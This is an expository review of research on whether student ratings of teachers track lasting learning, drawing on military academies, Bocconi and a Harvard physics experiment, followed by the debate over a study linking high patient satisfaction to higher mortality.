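This also affects the comparison with ratings. If ratings were related only to calculus results, the link between the two sets of estimates alone would produce a correlation of about -.25 between ratings and later results (.36 times -.68), close to the -.31 that Carrell and West found. Their data are good evidence that high ratings did not go with better later results, but much weaker evidence that they went with worse ones. In the abstract of their 2008 working paper, Carrell and West were more cautious, describing ratings across all subjects only as poor predictors of later achievement.

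### Bocconi University

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011; journal version 2014) reports a similar study at Bocconi, a private university that specialises in economics, management and law. It covers 1,206 students who entered in the autumn of 1998, the only year with usable records in which Bocconi randomly assigned students to classes separately for each compulsory course. In later years students kept the same classmates all year, so one teacher's effect can't be separated from another's.

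The compulsory courses included law, management, economics, mathematics and statistics. Classes usually had more than a hundred students. All the classes in a course followed one syllabus and sat an exam written by a senior teacher, but each teacher normally marked their own class's papers. The senior teacher checked only for large discrepancies between classes. A lenient marker could therefore raise a class's marks in the current course, though not in later courses with other teachers.

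Braga and colleagues measured teachers' effectiveness by comparing their students' marks in the other compulsory courses they took in the same term or later. They adjusted for each student's sex, family income, school grades and admission test score, then for the class's size, mix of students and lecture times. They also adjusted for the teacher's age, academic rank and research record, so the measure leaves out any part of teaching quality that is correlated with these.

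A teacher one standard deviation above average raised students' other marks by about 0.3 points on Italy's 30-point scale. Within a course, the gap between the best and worst teachers averaged 0.8 points, or 23% of a standard deviation in marks. Braga and colleagues had put the gap at 43% in a draft three months earlier, so the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis.

Some of the gap must also be due to chance. The estimated differences between teachers were more than twice as large for Economics students as for Management students, although the two groups sat in the same classes for their first three terms. Braga and colleagues analysed the groups separately, with fewer than twenty Economics students per class but more than a hundred Management students. Chance alone could make the estimates for such small groups vary that much more.

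Students filled in the questionnaire towards the end of term, before the exam. Teachers whose students did better in other courses received lower marks for overall quality, clarity and ability to generate interest, while teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam received higher marks on all three.

Braga and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in a teacher's effectiveness lowered the overall rating by half a standard deviation, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. They also report that effectiveness accounted for only about 2% of the variance in ratings among comparable classes, which corresponds to a correlation of about -.14. A drop of half a standard deviation therefore looks far too large for a typical difference between teachers of the same course. With that correlation, the higher-rated of two teachers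 is the more effective one about 46% of the time. Students' results in the teacher's own exam accounted for about 8% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of nearly .3.

The negative link only just passes the usual significance test, and the test probably overstates the evidence. The analysis counts the shared Economics and Management classes twice, which gives 230 classes when there were about 160.

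Bocconi still adds to the Air Force result, because Braga and colleagues estimated current and later effects in separate regressions. The shrinkage problem therefore doesn't arise, and ordinary noise would not make the link with ratings negative.

### How a rating can go up with this exam and down with the next

Suppose two calculus teachers each have forty lessons. One uses all of them to practise the types of question in the exam. The other uses ten to explain why the methods work, which is difficult and earns few marks that term. The first teacher's students feel well prepared, do slightly better in the exam and rate their teacher highly. The second teacher's students do better a year later in mechanics, when they meet problems that don't look like the ones in the calculus exam, but by then nobody asks them to rate their calculus teacher.

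Carrell and West express this as an equation:

later effect = ρ × current effect + φ

ρ is the proportion of the gain in current marks that persists, and φ is everything the teacher contributes to later results that the first exam does not measure. They estimate ρ at -.14, which is not significantly different from zero. If ρ is near zero, even a perfect measure of how much a teacher raised this term's marks would not help predict the lasting benefit. Teachers whose students do better later could then get lower ratings, if students find whatever produces φ unpleasant at the time.

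Braga and colleagues built a small model in which it is. A teacher divides the course between real teaching and drilling for the exam. The student's mark is

x = μh(e) + (1 − μ)d

where μ is the share of real teaching, e is the student's effort, h(e) is the mark that this effort earns under real teaching, and d is the mark that drilling alone gives everybody. Students want a high mark but dislike effort, so their satisfaction is

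U = x − e²/(2η)

where η is ability. Effort costs able students less.

Each student picks the effort that maximizes U. If the teacher shifts slightly towards real teaching, the student's satisfaction changes in proportion to h(e) − d. Any change in effort can be ignored because the student was already at the best level, where a little more or less makes no difference. Suppose drilling would get anyone 24 out of 30. A student whose effort would earn 28 under real teaching gains from the shift, and a student who would earn 21 loses. If students rate teachers by their own satisfaction, the able student rates the teacher who teaches for understanding higher, and the weak student rates the driller higher.

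The model therefore predicts that ratings should agree better with later results in classes with many able students. Because the questionnaires were anonymous, Braga and colleagues could only compare whole classes. They defined able students as those in the top quarter on the admission test. In the 56 classes with the highest share of able students, the estimated link between effectiveness and the overall rating was still negative, at -.14 on the paper's scale, compared with -.50 for all classes. But the link did not weaken gradually as the share of able students rose, and in the half of classes with the highest share it was, if anything, slightly stronger. The result therefore rests on those 56 classes, and only weakly supports Braga and colleagues' suggestion that universities could give the best students' opinions more weight.

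### Rain, warmth and fog

Another assumption of the model is that students rate how they feel about a course rather than simply reporting how good the teaching was. To test this, Braga and colleagues looked up the weather on the day each class filled in its forms. Ratings were higher on warm days and lower on rainy ones. Students rated the whole course and completed the forms before that day's lecture, so worse teaching on rainy days is unlikely to explain the lower ratings.

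Ratings for overall quality and clarity were also higher on foggy days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pleasant weather makes students more generous. By the paper's estimates, rain affected the overall rating more than a one-standard-deviation difference in teacher effectiveness did. Bocconi usually collected the forms in the last week of term, so there can't have been many different days to compare, and a single wet morning may have coincided with an unpopular course.

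If the weather does affect ratings, small differences between teachers' ratings are less trustworthy. But the weather doesn't explain why effective teachers would be rated lower, because they are as likely as other teachers to be rated on a rainy day. Adding the weather to the analysis barely changed the link between ratings and effectiveness.

### The Naval Academy and the competing explanations

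Lenient grading could explain the Bocconi results. Students who expect an easy mark may rate the teacher highly, work less and be poorly prepared for later courses. Braga and colleagues mention that teachers in Bocconi's core statistics course normally marked another class's papers, and that average grades rose substantially in the one year when they didn't. But leniency cannot explain the Air Force calculus results, because the professors there marked every exam jointly.

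Carrell and West lean towards teaching to the test. Professors at the academy saw the exam in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on it. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better in later courses, which would make sense if newcomers stuck closely to the tested material and older hands ranged more widely. (These comparisons use the same shrinkage estimates as the ones with ratings, so the contrast may look sharper than it is.)

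A third test comes from the US Naval Academy, which also assigns first-year students to teachers more or less at random and requires them to take follow-on courses. In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) used the academy's records from 1997 to 2017, which cover humanities and social sciences as well as science. For some courses they had two marks for each student, one from a common final exam that a committee graded and one that the student's own teacher decided. This let them distinguish teachers who raised exam results from teachers who gave higher grades.

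At the Naval Academy, teachers who raised common exam results also raised results in the next course. Teaching to the test would produce the opposite. The finding conflicts with the Air Force estimate that nothing carries over, although that estimate was very imprecise. The conflict may also reflect a difference in the exams, since teachers can only drill students for a test if they know roughly what will be in it. Professors at the Air Force Academy had advance copies, while at the Naval Academy the people who wrote and graded the common exams had no direct influence on course grades.

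Generous grading considerably worsened students' later results. Insler and colleagues think easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much work it takes. The effect was stronger outside science and engineering, and among women and extroverts.

Insler and colleagues took their ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students score teachers on overall quality and difficulty. Students of teachers with high overall scores did worse in the next course. But those teachers also tended to have low difficulty scores, and once the analysis held difficulty constant, students of teachers with higher overall scores did better in the next course.

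So the ratings contained useful information about lasting learning, but students' liking for easy courses outweighed it. A dean who looks only at the overall score could easily promote a popular but undemanding teacher. Insler and colleagues consider these teachers especially harmful because a normal evaluation doesn't reveal them, whereas easy teachers whom students dislike are simple to spot. The website's ratings come only from students who choose to post, but Insler and colleagues cite earlier research in which such ratings correlated above .6 with universities' own questionnaires.

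Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, offer a similar explanation from psychology. They reviewed studies that measured learning both at the end of a course and in later courses, and found the same reversal. They suggested that some kinds of difficulty lower ratings while improving learning. They would keep student ratings, but not as the only basis for judging a teacher.

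Undemanding teaching best explains the results at all three institutions, because it doesn't require the teacher to control the marks or know the exam. An Air Force professor who couldn't give easier grades could still demand less understanding. But one result from Bocconi doesn't fit well. Students' answers about whether the amount of study material was reasonable had almost no connection with the teacher's effectiveness. If good teachers had been unpopular for demanding more work, students would presumably have complained about it there. Perhaps the extra effort went into thinking harder about the same amount of reading, which the question wouldn't have measured.

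Later marks may also be a misleading measure of teaching. Carrell and West point out that students who did badly in calculus might work harder afterwards to repair their record. Their calculus professor would then appear to have taught them something lasting, when the improvement came from their own extra work. Braga and colleagues tested for this by allowing for each student's earlier grades, and their estimates of teacher effectiveness hardly changed. No comparable check is available for the Air Force results.

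### How widely the results apply

Two of these three institutions are military. Air Force students pay no fees, receive a monthly stipend and must serve for five years after graduating. Bocconi's students face an ordinary job market, which makes the broad similarity of the results more persuasive, but they all enrolled in the same year. All three institutions are selective. If Braga and colleagues are right that weaker students are the ones who mark down demanding teachers, the problem could be worse at universities with more weak students.

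The Air Force results come from calculus, where later courses depend directly on earlier ones, but the evidence also covers other subjects. Bocconi's results included law and management, and Insler and colleagues found that lenient grading did the most harm in subjects such as English.

Later marks are also only one sign of lasting learning. They show how well students do in subsequent exams, which at Bocconi include exams taken in the same term. The researchers did not retest students on the original material years later. Braga and colleagues estimate that teaching one standard deviation better is worth about 60 euros a year in pay, but they calculated this by multiplying the effect on grades by the usual relationship between grades and starting pay, not by comparing the pay of students who had different teachers.

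Studies of compulsory courses also miss a good teacher's ability to persuade students to continue with the subject. Carrell and West cite a 2009 study by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos, who found that teachers' ratings were related to whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. At a university where students choose their courses, a well-liked calculus teacher might produce more engineers even if each of them knew slightly less calculus. The Air Force data can't show this because every student there has to take aeronautics.

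## A Harvard physics experiment on feeling of learning and actual learning

The studies at the two military academies and Bocconi used administrative records, so the researchers had to infer what popular teachers did differently. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) instead taught the same physics students by two methods, and the students learned more from the one they rated lower.

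### How the experiment worked

The experiment took place in two introductory mechanics courses at Harvard. The courses had 157 students in total, and 149 completed the experiment. In the twelfth week of a fifteen-week term, the researchers randomly split each course into two groups. The groups went to separate rooms, each with an instructor new to the students.

In the first class, on static equilibrium (the balance of forces on an object at rest), group A had an active class while group B had a lecture. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods but kept their instructors, so every student experienced both methods and both instructors taught both ways. Because of this crossover design, neither the students' ability nor their generosity as raters can explain a difference between the methods.

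Both classes covered the same content, with the same slides and a handout of the main equations and some sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help. The instructor then presented the same solution as in the lecture. Even in the active class, the instructor spent about half the time explaining.

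At the end of each class, students rated four statements from 1 to 5: that they enjoyed the class, that they felt they had learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses used this method. Deslauriers and colleagues call the combined score "feeling of learning", though it resembles what ordinary teaching questionnaires measure. Students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. One of the researchers wrote it from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides or handouts, and the instructors did not see the test.

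The instructors already favoured active learning. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* identifies them as Louis Deslauriers and Logan McCarty, the paper's first two authors. Their enthusiasm might have helped students in the active class do better on the test, but it is unlikely to explain why that class got lower ratings. McCarty, a former opera singer, is also a gifted lecturer, and the instructors tried to make the lectures as fluent as they could.

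### The size of the gap

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. Compared with the lecture group, a median student would move to roughly the 68th percentile in test scores and the 29th in feeling of learning. A commenter on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post about the study, *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they’re learning less!* (2023), puts the test gain at about one more correct answer out of twelve.

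Students rated the lecture higher on all four statements for both topics, and it made little difference who was teaching. At the Air Force Academy, a highly rated professor might also have been funnier or kinder than the others, but at Harvard the same instructor got lower ratings from a similar class simply for making students try the problems first.

The Harvard students misjudged which method had taught them more a few minutes earlier, whereas Air Force students' ratings agreed modestly with results in the current course but not with results in later ones. Timing may explain the difference, because students have marks to go on by the end of a term, but the Harvard students rated a single class before they had any feedback on what they had learned. Ratings of a whole course could therefore be less misleading than ratings of a single class.

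In the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers says that actual learning and feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". This is true when comparing the two teaching methods but, as with class averages, it need not be true of individual students. If the teaching method were the only link between the two measures, their correlation across individual results would be about -0.06 (-0.56 × 0.46, divided by four because half the results come from each method).

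Students' feelings of learning did match their test scores in one respect. They felt they had learned more about static equilibrium than about fluids, and they scored higher on static equilibrium too. Both differences were 0.44 standard deviations. The static equilibrium test may just have been easier, though.

### Why effort might feel like failure

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for their own understanding. Students who watch an expert solve a problem may never notice the step they couldn't have done themselves. When they try the problem, they get stuck at that step and feel incompetent, even though getting stuck prepares them to understand the solution.

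Beginners have difficulty correcting this impression because recognising a correct solution takes much the same knowledge as producing one. Without that knowledge, they have to judge by other signs, such as how clear and well organised the class seemed. Feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students who had started the course with a better grasp of mechanics, which offers some support for this explanation, though the result was only moderately significant.

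The researchers also interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about working in groups, which teachers often assume is what students dislike.

The paper's statistical evidence for the role of fluency is weaker. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for that rating, the teaching method no longer made a significant difference to the feeling of learning. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the effectiveness rating as a measure of fluency because students in interviews said they took it to mean clarity, organisation and flow. But the rating was also one of the four closely related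 statements used to measure the feeling of learning, and a student who liked the class would probably have agreed with all four.

Laboratory research supports the mechanism better. In one experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues cite, students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who watched the poor speaker expected to remember less but remembered just as much. *On Students' (Mis)judgments of Learning and Teaching Effectiveness* (Carpenter, Witherby and Tauber, 2020) reviews such research and concludes that students often overestimate their learning when a lesson takes little effort and seems fluent and enthusiastic. In the experiments reported in *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019), learners tended to take mental effort as a sign that a study method wasn't working, but those who chose the more effortful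 method remembered more in the long run.

Gelman doubts that students read effort as a sign of poor learning. He finds it more plausible that struggling with problems shows them how much they don't know. If so, their lower ratings partly reflected a more accurate view of their own knowledge, and the students who had just heard a lecture were the ones who overestimated their learning. The experiment can't settle this, because students didn't predict their test scores. It shows that they ranked the two methods in the wrong order, but not whether they were overconfident after the lecture or too pessimistic after the active class. In either case, a dean who used these ratings to choose between the methods would choose the one that taught students less.

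Another commenter on the post suggests that the lecturers, who had more time to talk, may have added remarks and connections that the test didn't cover. If so, students were right that they had heard more. The identical slides and handouts limit this possibility but don't rule it out.

The Harvard results do not make confusion a good measure of teaching. Martella, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Intensity and Integration of Active Learning and Lecture*, randomly assigned 146 undergraduates to learn biological classification from a video lecture or from a matching exercise with no lecture. The lecture group did better on the test. In a second experiment, students who alternated between short stretches of lecture and exercises did better than those who had only a lecture. The Harvard active class also combined the two, with an explanation after every problem. Students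 who are simply lost may be right when they say they are learning little.

### Telling students about the illusion

Deslauriers and colleagues then tried warning students that fluent lectures can mislead. Near the start of a physics course that used the same active method, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on this and on the evidence for active learning. In a survey at the end of term, over 65% of students said their opinion of the method's effectiveness had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it.

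The researchers report no comparison group that missed the talk, and they say students can come to value active learning over a term without any prompting. They also don't report whether the talk made ratings more accurate. A talk that persuades students to trust difficult classes could raise the ratings of a badly run active class as much as those of a well-run one.

Explaining the value of group work may also be less effective than letting students discover it for themselves. *Preparation for future active learning* (2022) describes a course in which instructors had students struggle with a problem, asked them which teaching method they thought worked best, and only then showed them the research. These students seemed more receptive to group work than others who had started with the explanation. But the course also moved from a lecture hall to a room designed for group work, which could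 have made students more receptive.

Laboratory results on correcting such illusions are discouraging. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) reports four experiments on correcting mistaken beliefs about memory, such as the belief that words in larger type are easier to remember. Feedback didn't reliably help, whether or not it directly addressed the participants' misjudgements. The type-size illusion shrank over repeated rounds when participants also had a better cue to go on, but this happened with or without feedback.

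### Medical students and whole courses

The Harvard result comes from eight class sessions in one subject at one very selective university. The closest replication, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect on ratings. It reports a crossover trial with 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, who studied high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms. The trial used the same four survey statements as the Harvard study and 12-question tests written by independent authors. The table gives the difference between the active class and the lecture in standard deviations.

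| Students | Test score | Feeling of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard undergraduates | +0.46 | -0.56 |
| Baylor medical students | +0.27 | +0.56 |
| Baylor, upper half by first-year grades | +0.05 | +0.48 |
| Baylor, lower half | +0.48 | +0.64 |

Boedeker and colleagues suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better judges of their own learning. Their results for the two halves of the class fit this suggestion poorly, though the estimates for each half are imprecise. The stronger students felt they had learned much more from the active class than from the lecture, but their test scores were almost the same after both. A simpler explanation is that the Baylor class was less of a struggle. Students discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, and they had already taken team-based classes in their first year.

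Ratings can also favour an active method that teaches no more than a lecture. *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions* describes a course in which researchers randomly assigned students to lectures or to a "flipped" class, which covers the material beforehand and uses class time for exercises. Exam scores were the same, but the flipped class got higher ratings, and its students thought they had learned more. Students in the lecture section believed they were doing worse than the others, although they could look up the class average at any time. When everyone in a year group had the same format, the difference in perceived learning disappeared. Perhaps students were partly rating what they thought they were missing. The Harvard students also knew that the other room was using a different method.

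The evidence is mixed on whether the preference for lectures fades over a term. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey of students about whole courses. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. This is only an association, and the courses may have differed in other ways. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course he and his colleagues had converted to active learning. If that is typical, a teacher who switches to active learning might get worse ratings for a few weeks but not at the end of the course, when universities usually collect them.

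The learning advantage of active teaching can apparently last a whole course. *Students taught by a first-time instructor using active learning teaching strategies* (2020) compares two physics classes, one taught actively by a beginner and the other by a highly regarded lecturer. The beginner's students did better on nearly every exam question. But each method had only one teacher, so some of the difference could be due to the teachers.

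Deslauriers later helped study students who liked active teaching from the start. In *Active learning at a graduate summer school*, Kamp, Deslauriers and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 physics graduate students whose lecturers added short group discussions to some lectures. At the end of the week, 33 of the 36 who replied wanted more teaching like this in future courses, and nobody disagreed. The researchers did not test what the students had learned, and they worded all four end-of-week statements about the teaching, including this one, in the method's favour. Because the discussions were short, these students also had much less time to feel lost than the Harvard undergraduates did.

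## The dispute over whether satisfied patients die sooner

In 2012 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that the most satisfied quarter of American patients had a 26% higher death rate over the next few years than the least satisfied quarter. This is the best-known evidence against patients' ratings. Unlike the Harvard experiment, which randomly assigned students to a lecture or an active class, the study used a national survey, so its results depend on statistical adjustment. Later analyses of the same survey found the link again, but there are good reasons to doubt that the care behind the high ratings caused the deaths.

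### The 2012 study

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which follows each representative sample of Americans for two years and excludes people living in institutions. The study included 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor or clinic in the previous year. For 36,428 of them, it also used death records up to the end of 2006. These covered an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 people died.

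The study's measure of satisfaction combined five questions from the CAHPS survey of health plans. In four, patients reported how often doctors and other staff had listened carefully, explained things understandably, shown respect for what they had to say, and spent enough time with them. In the fifth, they rated all their health care from 0 to 10. So the study mostly measured patient experience, although its title refers to satisfaction. The questions also covered everyone who had treated the patient in the past twelve months, so the score isn't a rating of any one doctor.

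Fenton and colleagues divided patients into quarters by this score and compared the groups' health care in the following year and their deaths. They adjusted for age, sex, education, income, insurance, smoking, eight chronic diseases, self-reported health, and how much care patients had used in the first year.

| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter compared with least satisfied | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
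| Any emergency visit (odds ratio) | 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Any hospital admission (odds ratio) | 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Total spending | +8.8% | +1.6% to +16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +9.1% | +2.3% to +16.4% |
| Death (hazard ratio) | 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |

A hazard ratio compares death rates at any given moment. If the ratio stayed at 1.26 for life, a patient from the most satisfied quarter would die before one from the least satisfied quarter about 56% of the time. The two middle quarters had death rates close to that of the least satisfied (ratios of 1.08 and 1.02), so the excess appeared only in the most satisfied quarter.

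### Could pleasing care be harmful?

Fenton and colleagues suggested that the most satisfied patients may have received more care they didn't need. Patients often ask for tests and treatments of little benefit, and they tend to be happier when doctors agree, as doctors often do. But unnecessary care can cause side effects and complications. The most satisfied patients had more hospital admissions but, if anything, fewer emergency visits, so the team wondered whether more of their admissions were for planned, less urgent treatment. They also cited research on Medicare patients in which death rates were higher in regions that treated similar patients more intensively.

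In a commentary published with the study and quoted at length in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction* (2012), the physician Brenda Sirovich described how unnecessary care could leave everyone pleased. An unnecessary scan has a good chance of finding some abnormality. Treatment then seems to work, because the patient would have been fine anyway. Sirovich's example is the most common type of thyroid cancer, whose recorded incidence had tripled in thirty years. Many of the extra cases were tiny cancers that would never have caused symptoms, but patients treated for one may well believe that a vigilant doctor saved their lives.

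The survey did not establish whether patients had asked for their treatment, whether they needed it, or whether it contributed to their deaths. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that some people may be inclined both to like their doctors and to receive more optional care, whatever the doctors do. They asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, but also suggested that relaxing the incentives tied to satisfaction might help doctors be truthful with patients.

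A later study, *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, tested part of the explanation by comparing groups of patients who had different primary care doctors. Groups that received more low-value care did not rate their care better. The only notable difference was that they reported more appointments running late, by nearly half a point on a ten-point scale. This study is also correlational, and a group average could hide individual patients who were pleased to get a scan. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that doctors earn high scores by providing low-value care.

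### The objections

Sirovich was already worried by the size of the effect, because the excess of deaths (26%) was much larger than the excess of hospital admissions (12%). A rough calculation from the published figures supports her concern. For every 1,000 patients, about ten more of the most satisfied than of the least satisfied went into hospital each year, and about two more died. If the extra admissions alone explained the extra deaths, nearly one in four of them would have had to be fatal. That is far too many for optional treatment, though extra drugs and outpatient procedures could have caused some of the deaths. The true effect may also be much smaller than the estimate. With a hazard ratio of 1.05, the bottom of the confidence interval, only about one in twenty of the extra admissions would have had to be fatal.

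That July, the journal published a letter about the study, *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), which offered several methodological reasons why patients with high scores might also have more admissions, higher spending and more deaths. Fenton, Bertakis and Franks (2012) replied in the same issue. Hays (2015), a researcher who has worked on the CAHPS surveys, gave a fuller list of objections in a talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*

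The most obvious objection is confounding by illness. Sicker patients are more likely to die, but they may also need more explanation and get more of their doctors' time, which would improve their answers to at least two of the five questions. Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the others. When they excluded patients with poor self-rated health and those with three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 (1.10 to 1.88). It should have fallen if very sick patients had produced the link. But the eight chronic diseases did not include cancer, and someone with a serious cancer may have no other disease and still describe their health as good.

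Hays also objected that the estimate makes good experiences look more dangerous than major chronic diseases. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the analysis already adjusted for patients' health reports, drugs and hospital stays, through which a chronic disease would normally show its effect. The figure for a disease therefore covers only the effect that remains after those adjustments have accounted for most of the harm. It doesn't measure the full danger of having diabetes, for example, and for similar reasons the 1.26 may not measure the danger of being satisfied with one's doctor.

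Another problem is timing. More than half of the deaths came over two years after the patient answered the questions, and more than half of the patients in the top quarter gave less favourable answers within a year. One set of answers is therefore a poor guide to the care someone received in the years before they died. But this alone can't explain the result, because random changes in ratings would normally weaken a link with death.

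### Deaths that care could not have prevented

Xu, Buta and colleagues, including Hays, reanalysed the 2000–2005 data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2014). They separated deaths that medical care could in principle have prevented from those it could not, such as deaths from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths in their analysis, about 270, were preventable in this sense. The table gives hazard ratios from Hays's talk.

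| Care experience | Deaths care could prevent | Deaths care could not prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second quarter | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Third quarter | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Highest quarter | 1.23 (p = .32) | 1.26 (p = .03) |

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues emphasise that the link between satisfaction and death was significant only for deaths that care could not prevent. But for the most satisfied quarter of patients, the ratios for preventable and unpreventable deaths are almost the same. The ratio for preventable deaths is not significant because it is based on about a quarter as many deaths, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.9. The results therefore do not rule out a higher risk of preventable death among satisfied patients.

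The similarity of the two ratios is more informative. Unmeasured illness would raise both kinds of death, as in the table. If patients gave high ratings because their care was technically good, the highest quarter should have had fewer preventable deaths, and there is no sign of that. The comparison is a weaker test of overtreatment, because it sorts deaths by whether good care could have prevented them, while Fenton and colleagues were concerned with care that does harm. A patient with incurable cancer can still die sooner because of a needless operation.

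Xu and colleagues also compared patients who were in the most satisfied quarter two years running with those who were in the least satisfied quarter both times. If pleasing care were dangerous, the consistently satisfied patients should have fared worst. Their hazard ratio was only 1.09 (p = .54), but the p-value implies a confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.4, which doesn't rule out the original 1.26.

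Of the five questions, only the one about time was significantly related to death. Patients who said their doctors always spent enough time with them had a hazard ratio of 1.17 (p = .03), compared with 0.98 for careful listening and 1.10 for a high overall rating. This fits the idea that doctors give more time to patients who are seriously ill. But with five questions tested, one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

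Both sides have cited the reanalysis in their favour. It found a significant link between satisfaction and deaths from all causes, and the original team later described it as a replication. *Patient Experience Surveys Are Not Harming Patients or Physicians*, a reply by Hays, Elliott and Cleary to a 2022 commentary that had cited the original study, says that Xu and colleagues found serious flaws that led to incorrect conclusions. It does not mention a larger study that the original team published in 2019. Hays, Elliott and Cleary have all published work on developing CAHPS surveys, while the original team worked in a department of family medicine, where doctors have their own reasons to dislike being rated.

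### The larger study

*Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) used the same survey and five questions but covered 92,952 adults from 2000 to 2015. Fenton was again an author. To reduce the timing problem, the study counted only the 907 deaths that occurred during each person's two years in the survey. It then adjusted for characteristics in three steps, adding more each time. The table gives odds ratios for death compared with the least satisfied quarter.

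| Adjusted for | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most satisfied quarter (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, region and insurance | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 (0.73 to 1.14) |
| The above, plus patients' reports of their health | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98) |
| The above, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.59 (1.26 to 2.02) |

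The paper's abstract calls these hazard ratios, but they come from logistic regression, which produces odds ratios. The difference hardly matters here because only about 1% of the patients died.

When the team adjusted only for demographics, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. The link appeared when the team also adjusted for patients' reports of their health, a rating from excellent to poor and two scores from a twelve-question form on physical and mental health. It barely changed when they added diagnoses and use of care. Jerant and colleagues saw this as evidence against confounding by illness. If satisfied patients died sooner because they were sicker, adjusting for illness should have weakened the link rather than created it.

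Jerant and colleagues also found the link between satisfaction and mortality only in women. Women generally had a lower risk of death than men, but women in the most satisfied quarter did not. The researchers had not predicted this, and sex was the only one of at least seven characteristics that made a significant difference (p = .01). They speculated that women might receive more low-value care, but rightly treated the result as tentative.

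Another possibility is that doctors and nurses pay more attention to patients who are dying. Elliott, Haviland and colleagues (2013) studied 402,593 members of Medicare's managed care plans, 12,102 of whom died within a year of answering a survey. After adjustment for several measures of health, those who died had reported slightly better experiences of getting care quickly, by about 2%. Jerant and colleagues replied that satisfied patients rated their own health better, even when everyone who died was excluded. But only 1% of their sample died, so excluding them could hardly have changed the pattern, and the dying could still have received extra attention. The 2019 study counted only deaths within two years, so many of the patients who died were closer to death when they answered than those in the 2012 study.

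### How adjusting for self-rated health could create the link

The argument from the three steps assumes that each adjustment makes the estimate more accurate. Adjusting for self-rated health may not, because people's ratings of their own health depend on temperament as well as illness. The following explanation is an inference from the published figures, and Jerant and colleagues did not test it.

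In a hypothetical group of 4,000 patients, half are cheerful and half are gloomy, and each half has equal numbers of healthy and sick people. The cheerful patients rate their doctors highly and rate their own health one step higher than gloomy patients with the same illness. Deaths depend only on illness.

| Patients (1,000 of each) | Rating of doctors | Rating of own health | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
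| Cheerful and healthy | High | Excellent | 5 |
| Cheerful and sick | High | Good | 15 |
| Gloomy and healthy | Low | Excellent to good, recorded as good | 5 |
| Gloomy and sick | Low | Poor | 15 |

Twenty of the 2,000 satisfied patients die, and so do twenty of the 2,000 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction is unrelated to death. An analyst who wants to account for illness might then compare only patients who rate their own health the same. Among those who say their health is good, every satisfied patient is sick and every dissatisfied one is healthy. The satisfied patients now appear three times as likely to die, although their doctors treated everyone equally well.

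Real self-ratings are much less distorted than this, but even a modest influence of temperament could matter. Suppose satisfaction is unrelated to true frailty, self-rated health correlates at -.5 with frailty and .25 with satisfaction, and each standard deviation of frailty triples the odds of death. In a bell-curve model, the most satisfied quarter would be about a third of a standard deviation frailer than the least satisfied quarter at the same level of self-rated health, and would have about 45% higher odds of death. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows that the effect could be nearly as large as the one in the 2019 study.

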